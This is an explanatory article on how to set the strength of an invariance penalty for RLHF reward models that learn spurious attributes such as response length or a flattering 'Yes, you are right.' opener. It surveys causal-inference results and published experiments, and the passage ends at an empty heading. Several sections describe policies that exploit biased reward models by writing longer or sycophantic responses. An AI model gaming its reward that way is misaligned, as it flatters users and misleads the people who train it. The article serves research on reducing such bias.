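# Choosing the strength of an invariance penalty for reward models without out-of-distribution preference data

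## Reward models, spurious attributes and the penalty weight

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit the reward model to those judgements. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human raters in this second stage because they could not read everything the policy writes.

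This works only to the extent that the scores reflect what people value in a response, and reward models often learn to reward other attributes too. If longer answers won more often in the training data, the reward model may score long answers higher whatever they contain, and the policy will learn to write longer ones. One remedy is to add a penalty to the reward model's training loss that grows when the scores depend on length. Whoever trains the model must choose the penalty's weight.

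### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Raters only ever say which response they prefer, so something has to connect their choices to numerical scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

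$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the preference loss

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

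This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the likelihood unchanged. Preference pairs therefore don't determine whether an answer to one prompt should score higher than an answer to another, which causes some trouble when a penalty compares scores across prompts.

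### How a spurious attribute enters the labels

A spurious attribute $Z$ is a property of a response that correlates with preference in the training data but should not change the response's score. Two examples are the length of a response and whether it opens with "Yes, you are right."

Length can predict which response annotators prefer even when they follow their instructions exactly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, note that instructions tell annotators to choose the more informative response, and more information usually takes more words. It is also debatable whether length is spurious at all. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length may well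 not meet this definition, since a longer answer sometimes contains something the user needed.

The second example is artificial. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer to a question and admits to being unsure. They then put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with a probability of 80% and in front of the rejected response with a probability of 20%. The phrase is a crude version of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes whether or not it is true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain that sycophancy arises naturally when raters favour responses that agree with the user's stance and a reward model fitted to their choices learns the same bias. In the artificial prompts, the user's suggestion is always correct, so the phrase is true, but it still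 counts as spurious because somebody has decided that the score should depend only on the answer that follows it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state that the analyst must make this judgement separately for each application.

The share of pairs in which the attribute points to the preferred response is the agreement rate, $\rho$. If exactly one response in each pair carries the phrase, the artificial data have $\rho = 0.8$, and the other 20% are conflict pairs, in which the phrase sits on the response that lost. It is easy to work out what the Bradley-Terry loss makes of this. Take a reward model that can detect the phrase and nothing else, and that adds a bonus $b$ when the phrase is present. Its loss is

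$$-0.8 \log \sigma(b) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-b),$$

which is smallest where $\sigma(b) = 0.8$, that is at $b = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. For a general agreement rate the bonus is $\log\big(\rho/(1-\rho)\big)$, and it vanishes only at $\rho = 0.5$. A real reward model also detects quality and will settle on some other bonus. But as long as the phrase helps to predict choices that the model's other features leave uncertain, the loss rewards using it.

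### Counterfactual invariance and what replaces it

What one would like instead is for the score to stay put when only the attribute changes. Veitch and colleagues named this property counterfactual invariance. In the notation that Wang and colleagues use for reward models, it reads

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $T$ is the prompt together with the response, and $T(z)$ is the prompt and response that would have existed if the attribute had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. An answer should get the same score with the flattering opening as without it.

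The definition is hard to apply because it concerns responses that nobody wrote. Each response in a dataset has one length, and the dataset lacks a longer or shorter version that is otherwise the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data as a case of the basic difficulty of causal inference, because a rater's choice is recorded only for the pair the rater saw. With the phrase, one can create the missing version by deleting four words. Length allows no such edit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response of length 100, for which a counterpart of length 50 is very hard to produce. Cutting half the words would also remove some of the content.

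Veitch and colleagues proposed a way around the missing data. They drew causal graphs of how the text, the label and the attribute come about, and read off statistical conditions that any invariant predictor must satisfy. Anyone with ordinary data in which $Z$ is on record can measure these. The simplest condition is independence,

$$r(T) \perp Z,$$

which requires the scores to have the same distribution at every value of the attribute.

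Invariance implies independence (given the right causal graph), but the converse is false. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if $Z$ changed. One of their constructions carries over to rewards. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to long responses and −1 to short ones on half of all prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. If long and short responses are equally common in both halves, their scores have the same distribution, so the score is independent of length. Yet switching any response between long and short would flip its score.

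Fawkes and Evans also show that for almost all discrete causal models in which every variable depends on $Z$, the only invariant functions are constants. This is particularly relevant to length, because it is hard to name a property of a text that would stay the same if its length were halved. Requiring strict invariance to length might therefore leave a reward model with nothing to score. The theorem is about discrete models, so I would not rely on it too heavily here, but it does suggest trying to reduce the reward's dependence on length rather than eliminate it.

 

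### The penalized loss

To turn independence into something a training run can minimize, Wang and colleagues, like Veitch and colleagues before them, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[f(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f(t)]\big)^2.$$

A similarity measure called a kernel determines the class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions. The formula gives the largest squared difference between the averages of any function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ under the two distributions. With the common Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the MMD is sensitive to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

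For the phrase there are two distributions to compare, the scores of responses with it and the scores of responses without it. Length takes too many values for that, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins by length and compare every bin with every other. Their full training loss is

$$L_\lambda(r) = L_{\text{pref}}(r) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\, p_{m'}(r)\big),$$

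where $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.

A value of $\lambda$ means little on its own. Ten bins make 45 pairs and thirty make 435, so unless the penalty is divided by the number of pairs, the same $\lambda$ can have a much stronger effect with thirty bins. The MMD also compares raw scores from different prompts, so a model can in principle lower the penalty by shifting all the scores for some prompts up or down, without changing how it ranks the responses to any prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note that their linear measure of how far a reward relies on a feature is also sensitive to such shifts.

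The loss above contains the marginal penalty, which pools chosen and rejected responses within each bin. The conditional penalty compares the bins separately among chosen responses and among rejected responses, then adds the results. (Li and colleagues describe the method as pulling the chosen and rejected distributions together, but neither version does that directly.) Suppose a reward model gives +1 to every chosen response and −1 to every rejected one, whether or not the phrase appears. At an agreement rate of 0.8, responses with the phrase have an average score of 0.6, because four fifths of them are chosen, and responses without it average −0.6. The marginal penalty is therefore large, while the conditional penalty is zero.

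The comparison between the conditional and marginal penalties can reverse when the spurious attribute is length. Suppose quality and length are unrelated among the responses, and raters favor long ones. A short response had to overcome this bias to win, so short winners are better on average than long winners. A reward model that scores only quality will therefore give short winners higher scores, so the conditional penalty will be positive, while the marginal penalty will be zero.

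Veitch and colleagues give a rule for choosing between the marginal and conditional penalties. The marginal penalty suits data in which the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to the attribute. The conditional penalty suits data in which the label causes the text, and some cases in which sample selection creates the link. They warn that the wrong penalty may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. Wang and colleagues derive the marginal form, which they call unconditional, from their causal graph and test the conditional form as a variant. The choice of penalty therefore comes before the choice of weight, and a value of $\lambda$ that suits one form may not suit the other.

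At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty has no effect, and training gives the ordinary reward model, including its bonus for flattery. At very large $\lambda$ the penalty dominates the objective. A model that gives every response the same score has zero penalty and a preference loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per pair, whatever the weight. The best model at a given $\lambda$ must do at least as well, so its penalty cannot exceed $(\log 2)/\lambda$. A large enough weight therefore makes the measured dependence arbitrarily small, but a model can achieve this by giving every response the same score, which makes it useless. Veitch and colleagues saw this with a text classifier, which returned the same label for every input when they regularized it too strongly.

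Other penalties also require choosing a weight $\lambda$. Li and colleagues penalize an estimate of the mutual information between the model's internal representation and the attribute. This covers non-linear dependence, whereas they note that earlier methods penalize the Pearson correlation between score and attribute and so capture only linear dependence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation into a part that feeds the score and a part that should not matter. An adversarial head, which is a small auxiliary predictor, learns to predict preferences from the second part, while the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail. This method does not require naming the attribute in advance, but its loss has four weights to set instead of one.

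### The selection problem

Machine-learning practitioners divide labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to choose settings that training does not fit, such as $\lambda$, and the test set to estimate the final model's performance. That estimate is unbiased only if nobody has used the test set to make a choice. All three sets normally come from the same source, so the obvious score for choosing $\lambda$ is in-distribution accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher.

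Validation pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs contain the same spurious correlation, so they tend to favour a weak penalty. The pairs that matter come from a target distribution, where the attribute may predict quality less well, not at all, or in the opposite direction. In RLHF, this distribution consists largely of responses that the policy will write while it trains against the reward model. These responses are hard to label in advance because they depend on which reward model the developers choose.

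A developer can train one reward model $r_\lambda$ for each weight in some list $\Lambda$, and would like to ship the one with

$$\lambda^\star = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \ \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(r_\lambda),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}$ is accuracy on labelled pairs from the target distribution. Choosing $\lambda$ by that quantity is called oracle tuning, because it uses labels that the developer does not have. What the developer does have is the training pairs, held-out pairs like them, the recorded values of $Z$, and whatever edited or unlabelled responses can be produced cheaply. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed audit distribution cannot in general tell a successful correction from an overcorrection, so no amount of held-out data of the familiar kind will settle the choice without some further assumption about the target.

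## Why in-distribution accuracy favours a weak penalty

The attribute helps predict which response won in held-out pairs as well as in training pairs, so a penalty that stops the reward model from using it usually lowers in-distribution accuracy. A model with two features, which is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature, shows how large the drop can be and what a developer gains in return.

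### A model with two features

A reward model compares two responses to a prompt, given in random order. Let $Y=+1$ if the first is truly better and $Y=-1$ if the second is. The difference in their content, $X$, follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu Y$ and variance 1, so a larger $\mu$ makes the content a clearer sign of which response is better. The difference in the spurious attribute is $Z=+1$ if the attribute points to the first response and $Z=-1$ if it points to the second. $Z$ equals $Y$ with probability $\rho$, the agreement rate, and is independent of $X$ given $Y$. The reward model ranks the first response higher when $X+wZ$ is positive, where $w$ is the weight it gives to the attribute.

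The ranking is correct when $Y(X+wZ)>0$. Whichever response is better, $YX$ has mean $\mu$ and variance 1. In an agreement pair the attribute adds $w$ to this, and the ranking is correct with probability $\Phi(\mu+w)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In a conflict pair the attribute subtracts $w$. Accuracy is therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\rho(w) = \rho\,\Phi(\mu+w) + (1-\rho)\,\Phi(\mu-w).$$

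Its slope is $\rho\,\varphi(\mu+w)-(1-\rho)\,\varphi(\mu-w)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At $w=0$ this comes to $(2\rho-1)\,\varphi(\mu)$, which is positive whenever $\rho$ exceeds one half. So a reward model that ignores the attribute can always raise its accuracy by giving it a little weight: it gains on agreement pairs what it loses on conflict pairs, and there are more agreement pairs. Accuracy keeps rising until

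$$w^\star = \frac{\log\big(\rho/(1-\rho)\big)}{2\mu}.$$

Ordinary training finds the same weight, $w^\star$. Given $X$ and $Z$, the log-odds that the first response is better are $2\mu X + \log\big(\rho/(1-\rho)\big)Z$. This score difference minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss and ranks pairs exactly as $X+w^\star Z$ does. (The second term is the same bonus as for the flattering phrase, $\log 4$ at an agreement rate of 0.8.) The unpenalized model therefore has the highest in-distribution accuracy possible with these features. Accuracy keeps falling as a penalty pushes $w$ from $w^\star$ towards zero, so a developer who ranks penalty weights by in-distribution accuracy will choose $\lambda=0$.

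For $\mu=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the best weight on the attribute is 0.69. The next table compares a model that uses only content with one that gives the attribute this weight.

| Agreement rate in the test pairs | Content only ($w=0$) | Content and attribute ($w=0.69$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 68.7% |

A reward model that uses the attribute gains 4.7 points of accuracy in distribution and loses 15.4 points where the correlation has reversed. Its accuracy is 95.5% on agreement pairs and 62.1% on conflict pairs. Using the attribute improves accuracy as long as the agreement rate in the target distribution stays above about 66%, so a weak penalty is a mistake only if the correlation weakens by a fair amount.

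A larger validation set makes the wrong choice more certain. With 100 validation pairs at $\rho=0.8$, the model that uses the attribute scores higher almost nine times in ten. With 1,000 pairs, it scores higher more than 9,999 times in 10,000. More pairs give a more precise estimate of accuracy at an agreement rate of 0.8, but the developer needs to know accuracy at some other rate. Better labels would not help either, because the labels in this example already record the true preference. The negative result of Lamparth and colleagues likewise holds for audits with access to the true reward.

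The formula for $w^\star$ has $\mu$ in the denominator, so the best weight on the attribute grows as content becomes harder to judge. At $\mu=0.5$, content alone ranks only 69% of pairs correctly. The best weight doubles to 1.39, which raises in-distribution accuracy to 81% but lowers accuracy on conflict pairs to 19%, far below chance. Preference data are often this hard to predict.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for linear regression in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In their set-up, some features have the same relation to the target everywhere, while others consist of the target plus noise whose size differs between the training distribution and the new one. If the noise changes enough, adding an unstable feature to the regression lowers the loss in distribution and raises it out of distribution. They also doubt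 that more training data would help, since drawing more samples from a distribution does not remove its biases. Their theorem requires a sufficiently large shift, and under mild shifts in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance often rise together across models.

### The same trade-off in reward models

Length produces this pattern in real preference data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and tested them on 5,000 more. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. Their method fits a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone, then penalizes the correlation between the scores and these predictions. The resulting model was less accurate than an ordinary reward model where the chosen response was longer, more accurate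 where it was shorter, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model had not become worse at judging responses, because ranking by length alone would score 100% on the pairs with a longer chosen response without any understanding of the text.

The slight overall loss is roughly what one should expect. At an agreement rate of 0.58 and $\mu=1$, the best weight in the two-feature model is only 0.16, and it raises accuracy from 84.1% to 84.4%. With 5,000 test pairs, the standard error of that comparison is also about 0.3 points. When an attribute is this weakly correlated with preference, in-distribution accuracy barely distinguishes between penalty weights, and chance may well decide which looks best. The bias is still present even though it hardly affects overall accuracy, since accuracy is eight points higher on agreement pairs (87.7%) than on conflict pairs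 (79.9%).

Some other methods also show this trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compared methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Two existing methods for reducing length bias often lost accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was longer and gained accuracy where it was shorter. The paper's own method, which changes the activity of selected neurons when the reward model runs, improved accuracy on conflict pairs for length and two other attributes while maintaining overall performance. It reduced accuracy on conflict pairs for a fourth attribute, the number of paragraphs.

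Making a reward model less sensitive to length can lower its in-distribution accuracy by much more than a fraction of a point. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) balanced preference datasets so that the chosen response was longer about as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements about long answers to questions, balancing lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. On answers from Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Balancing discards some pairs, so part of the loss may come from having less training data. But a developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have rejected the balanced data in both cases.

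A loss of accuracy does not show that debiasing has worked. On a third dataset in the same experiments, balancing lowered accuracy by almost seven points but reduced the correlation with length only from 0.67 to 0.62. A form of data augmentation reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy on any. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation to 0.35 and raised accuracy by a point. Validation accuracy would have supported using this augmentation, but would not have shown that a good deal of the dependence on length remained.

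### The experiments of Veitch and colleagues

The experiments that introduced the MMD penalty as a way to achieve counterfactual invariance are from 2021 and concern text classifiers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists an MMD penalty for reward models only among work from 2025. The 2021 experiments are still worth knowing because they varied both the penalty weight and the strength of the correlation in the test data.

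Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict a label from a text. They added either the marginal or the conditional penalty to the usual classification loss, with log-spaced weights between 0 and 128, and used early stopping on the validation risk. One experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and the label was whether the reviewer had given four or five stars. They created a spurious attribute by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The suffix agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews, so it was as informative as one that agreed in 70%.

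Swapping the suffixes produces the exact counterfactual text that natural data lack. With the conditional penalty, Veitch and colleagues reduced the share of predictions that changed under this swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. In-distribution accuracy changed little in these cases, but it became very low when a strong marginal penalty achieved good invariance by their other measures. Fawkes and Evans later showed that invariant models are a vanishingly small share of the discrete models satisfying the relevant independence conditions, so the low sensitivity to the swap is an empirical finding about these reviews.

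The two-feature model suggests why the marginal penalty lowers accuracy so much on data like these, where the label comes first and shapes the text. At $\rho=0.8$ and $\mu=1$, the content difference averages 0.6 when $Z=+1$ and −0.6 when $Z=-1$, as the scores did in the earlier example of the flattering phrase. To give both groups the same average score difference, the model must set $w=-0.6$ and mark responses down for having the attribute. Its in-distribution accuracy is then 71.3%, well below the 84.1% of content alone. The conditional penalty pushes $w$ to zero instead. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that the marginal penalty biases the predictor in data with this structure unless one first reweights the examples to remove the correlation. A drop in validation accuracy can therefore come from the wrong form of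 penalty as well as from a high weight.

Veitch and colleagues also ran a more natural test, with sentiment as the spurious attribute and a review's star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. The label was either how many readers had found the review helpful, which the text causes, or whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", which causes the text. They again trained at an agreement rate of 0.3 and built test sets with other rates. Unpenalized classifiers lost accuracy quickly as the rate rose, and at 0.8 those predicting helpfulness did worse than chance. The two-feature model also does worse than chance when content predicts the label poorly. At $\mu=0.5$, the best weight for an agreement rate of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 47% at 0.8.

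Classifiers with a small value of the appropriate MMD did better out of distribution and somewhat worse in distribution, because they no longer relied on the correlation. The appropriate penalty was the marginal one for helpfulness and the conditional one for product category. When Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives in the category data, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the change.

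They reported results across the whole range of penalty weights but proposed no rule for choosing one. Choosing the classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy would have tended to favour a weak penalty and poor worst-case performance. Early stopping on validation risk also relies on the training distribution. Teney and colleagues found on two datasets that the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often not the best one out of distribution, so results obtained with early stopping may not show some of the robustness that the penalized classifiers had earlier in training.

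The last experiment shows what happens when the penalty is too strong. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Second sentences containing a word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so a classifier can learn to look for negation. Veitch and colleagues grouped the data by label and by the presence of a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty raised this considerably while slightly lowering overall accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not improve on the baseline. Too much regularization caused the single-label collapse described earlier, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. Such a collapse would also show up in ordinary validation accuracy. In-distribution accuracy can therefore rule out a penalty weight that is far too high, even though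 it is a poor guide to how low the weight should be.

### When invariance is the right goal

This does not show that the invariant model is preferable, but Veitch and colleagues prove that it is under certain conditions. The first condition limits what may change between training and use. They call two distributions causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph, each label has the same frequency in both, and they differ only in the non-causal link between label and attribute. That link may come from a common cause of the label and attribute or from how examples enter the sample. Preference pairs in random order meet the label requirement because the first response is then the better one half the time.

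Their theorem shows that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution also has the lowest risk, among invariant predictors, on every causally compatible target. This needs no further assumption if the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the association between the attribute and the label must be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text gives no more information about the label once the attribute and the part of the text it does not affect are known. The association must also come from selection alone or from a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, the unaffected part of the text must have an additive effect on the label.

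Preference data seems to belong to the second case, because raters read responses before they choose. The additivity condition then fits poorly, because the theorem requires a common cause to have an additive effect on the label, not just on the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common cause that shifts the score difference by a fixed amount changes the probability of a choice a lot when the two scores are close and hardly at all when they are far apart.

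A further theorem shows that the invariant predictor has the smallest risk of any predictor in the worst causally compatible target if the association is purely spurious, the parts of the text that involve both attribute and label carry no extra information about the label, and no value of the attribute completely determines the label. The two-feature model satisfies these conditions. With $w=0$ its accuracy is 84.1% at every agreement rate, whereas with any other weight it can fall to $\Phi(\mu-|w|)$, which is 62.1% at $w=0.69$.

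Without these conditions, invariance can discard information that would help in every distribution. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the label and the attribute are each 0 or 1, and the predictor's only input is 1 if both equal 1 and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 means that the label is 1, however the label and attribute are correlated. But changing the attribute can change the input, so an invariant predictor must ignore the input and return a constant. Length could cause the same problem for a reward model. A complete worked solution might occur only in responses that are both good and long, and a reward model strictly invariant to length could not reward it.

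Veitch and colleagues also note that their method requires the part of the text that the attribute does not affect to be statistically independent of the attribute. If the two have a common cause, the penalty will remove more than it should. For example, careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, and a penalty on length would then remove some of the credit for accuracy.

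The requirement that causal relationships stay the same is probably the hardest to meet in RLHF. Training a policy against the reward model changes how often length accompanies quality, but it also leads the policy to write new kinds of responses. The content features that separated good from bad responses in the training pairs may separate these less well. In the two-feature model, this would be a change in $\mu$, which lowers accuracy even at $w=0$. The theorem does not cover such a change.

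### When in-distribution accuracy does not mislead

If the attribute is uncorrelated with preference in the training data, $\rho$ is one half and the slope of accuracy at $w=0$ is zero. The curvature there is negative, so ignoring the attribute is best both in and out of distribution. Giving such an attribute a weight of 0.69 yields an accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 84.1% when ignoring it. Validation accuracy would reveal this mistake and reflect the full benefit of a penalty that corrects it.

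With limited data, a model may still give weight to an uncorrelated attribute because it picks up chance correlations, and a penalty can then help by reducing overfitting. Makar and colleagues tested this on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. When bird and background were uncorrelated in training, the MMD penalty performed better than their baselines on average over 20 simulations, both on the training distribution and under shift.

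Their explanation is that the penalty narrows the set of functions the model can learn without excluding the best one. For linear models they compare upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Let $A$ bound the length of the weight vector and $n$ be the number of examples. Let $B_\perp$ bound the size of the input along the direction in which the attribute shifts its average, and $B_\parallel$ the size of the rest. Without the penalty the bound is

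$$\frac{A\sqrt{B_\parallel^2+B_\perp^2}}{\sqrt n},$$

and if the penalty forces the MMD to zero it falls to $A B_\parallel/\sqrt n$. The saving is largest when the attribute accounts for much of the variation in the input, as a background does in a photograph, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Reward models trained on large preference datasets may therefore see less of this benefit.

Reduced overfitting can also matter when the correlation is strong. Makar and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data sampled so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 90% of cases. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On test data with the same correlation, an ordinary classifier scored 0.71, one with reweighted training data scored 0.86, and one with both reweighting and the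 MMD penalty scored 0.85. In-distribution performance clearly favoured the two more robust classifiers over the ordinary one, but it did not favour adding the penalty to reweighting. Adding the penalty did help when sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, raising the score from 0.69 to 0.75.

Accuracy on a public benchmark may also peak at a moderate penalty weight. Li and colleagues varied the weight of their mutual-information penalty and found that accuracy on RewardBench was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the reward model was already much less biased, and fell significantly at much larger weights. But RewardBench is not a sample from their training distribution, and the attribute may be less useful there than in the training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution could therefore still have peaked at a smaller weight.

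## How published reward-model methods set the weight

Anyone adopting one of these penalties will want to know what weight its inventors used, which values they tried, what data they used to compare those values, and whether they state a rule that others could follow. It also helps to check whether the main results come from the same data, because that would make them look too good.

### Grids without a selection rule

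Wang and colleagues tested their MMD penalty on four kinds of bias. For the flattering-phrase bias, they list weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 10 for both the marginal and the conditional penalty. They say they chose the weights from this list, but don't say which ones or by what measure.

They then trained policies against the reward models, sampled 50 responses to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained "Yes, you are right." Averaged over three runs, this happened for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

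It is hard to tell from these differences how often the policies used the phrase. A policy that used it in 99% of responses to every prompt would use it in all 50 responses for only about 60% of prompts. If each policy used the phrase at the same rate for all prompts, the three results would imply rates of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. If the rate varied between prompts, the average could be much lower, down to about 20% for the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty may therefore have removed the phrase from most responses or from very few.

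The published results don't report how often the policy used the phrase before reinforcement learning, which would help in interpreting them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned that starting policy on chosen responses, four fifths of which contained the phrase in the artificial data, and they note that it tends to produce the phrase by default. A reward model whose score doesn't depend on the phrase doesn't directly push the policy to use it more or less often. If the starting policy used the phrase 80% of the time, it would use it in all 50 responses for about one prompt in 70,000. A policy that does so for 19.78% of prompts would then still have learned to use the phrase more.

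The missing weights also make the two penalties hard to compare. The conditional penalty should suit these data better, as the earlier example of the phrase showed, but it may also have done better because its weight happened to be better chosen.

For length, Wang and colleagues combined five weights (0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100) with 10, 20 or 30 length bins. They trained policies against each of the 15 resulting reward models at four strengths of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, for 60 runs in total. For comparison, they trained 56 policies against an ordinary reward model, varying the same penalty, the learning rate and an explicit deduction for length. They plotted all the runs but did not choose a weight, so the comparison shows what the method can achieve for someone who already knows which runs turned out well.

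It makes sense to vary the number of bins together with the weight because both affect the penalty's strength. By the pair counts given earlier, a weight of 1 with 30 bins is about as strong as a weight of 10 with 10 bins. More bins also leave fewer responses in each. With 128 pairs in a batch and 30 bins, each bin has about four chosen responses on average, so the conditional penalty's MMD estimates will be noisy.

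Wang and colleagues also used reward models trained at different weights to rank 50 sampled responses per prompt. Short responses ranked higher as the weight increased. This confirms that the weight acts in the intended direction, but it doesn't show when to stop increasing it, because the same trend would continue if the reward model began to penalize length.

Their fourth experiment concerns discrimination by age, gender and race. They set aside 5% of 35,567 preference pairs for validation but do not explain how they used them. They plot discrimination scores and win rates for a range of weights. The win rates change little, which is reassuring about the penalty's side effects. However, they do not say which weight they used for their main results.

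Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, add an invariance penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from preference pairs. They acknowledge that the right weight depends strongly on the data and that they have no automatic way to tune it.

### When low bias comes with low accuracy

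Wang and colleagues do report the weights they chose for their experiment on concept bias. The task is to label a review as positive or negative. The chosen response is the correct label, and the rejected response is the wrong one. They altered three sets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to a concept, such as food or acting. A policy trained on these data may learn to label any review that mentions food as positive.

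They measured the policies' accuracy on reviews with and without the concept. They also measured bias, which is positive if the policy favors the label "positive" when the concept is present and negative if it favors "negative". The next table averages their results over the three concepts in each dataset. It combines the two accuracies and shows the size of the bias without its sign.

| Reviews | Penalty | Weight | Average accuracy | Average size of bias |
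|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 0 | 69.6% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Marginal | 0.5 | 97.4% | 3.8 |
| IMDB | None | 0 | 74.1% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 0.3 | 59.1% | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal | 3 | 87.9% | 11.7 |
| Amazon | None | 0 | 63.2% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Conditional | 0.1 | 83.3% | 1.8 |
| Amazon | Marginal | 1 | 61.8% | 2.3 |

The IMDB results show the risk of choosing a weight by measured bias alone. The conditional penalty cut the bias by two thirds, but accuracy fell to 60.6% on reviews without the concept and 57.6% on reviews with it. The ordinary model scored about 74% on both, and the model with the marginal penalty scored about 88%. Selecting for low bias would have picked the least accurate of the three. Random guessing would have even less bias, since the guesses would not depend on the concept.

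Invariance does not require this loss of accuracy. The concept is in the review, so the correct and incorrect labels share it. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to every correct label and −1 to every incorrect one. Its scores have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present, both overall and among chosen responses. Both penalties are therefore zero, so a perfect classifier minimizes the penalized loss at any weight. Something probably went wrong in training, and a weight that was too strong early on is only one possible cause.

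A conditional weight of 0.1 worked very well on the other two datasets, but Wang and colleagues give no IMDB results at other weights, so it's unclear whether 0.1 would have worked there too. The marginal penalty did best on IMDB but did not improve accuracy on Amazon, where the conditional penalty raised it by 20 points. Neither form was reliably better, even though the task, the base model and the other training settings stayed the same. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

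Individual rows may be unreliable. On Yelp, the conditional penalty raised accuracy by almost 29 points, which seems too much to attribute to removing a bias of 14 points. Wang and colleagues mention no repeated runs for this experiment, so differences between training runs may account for some of these gaps.

### Choosing on a public benchmark

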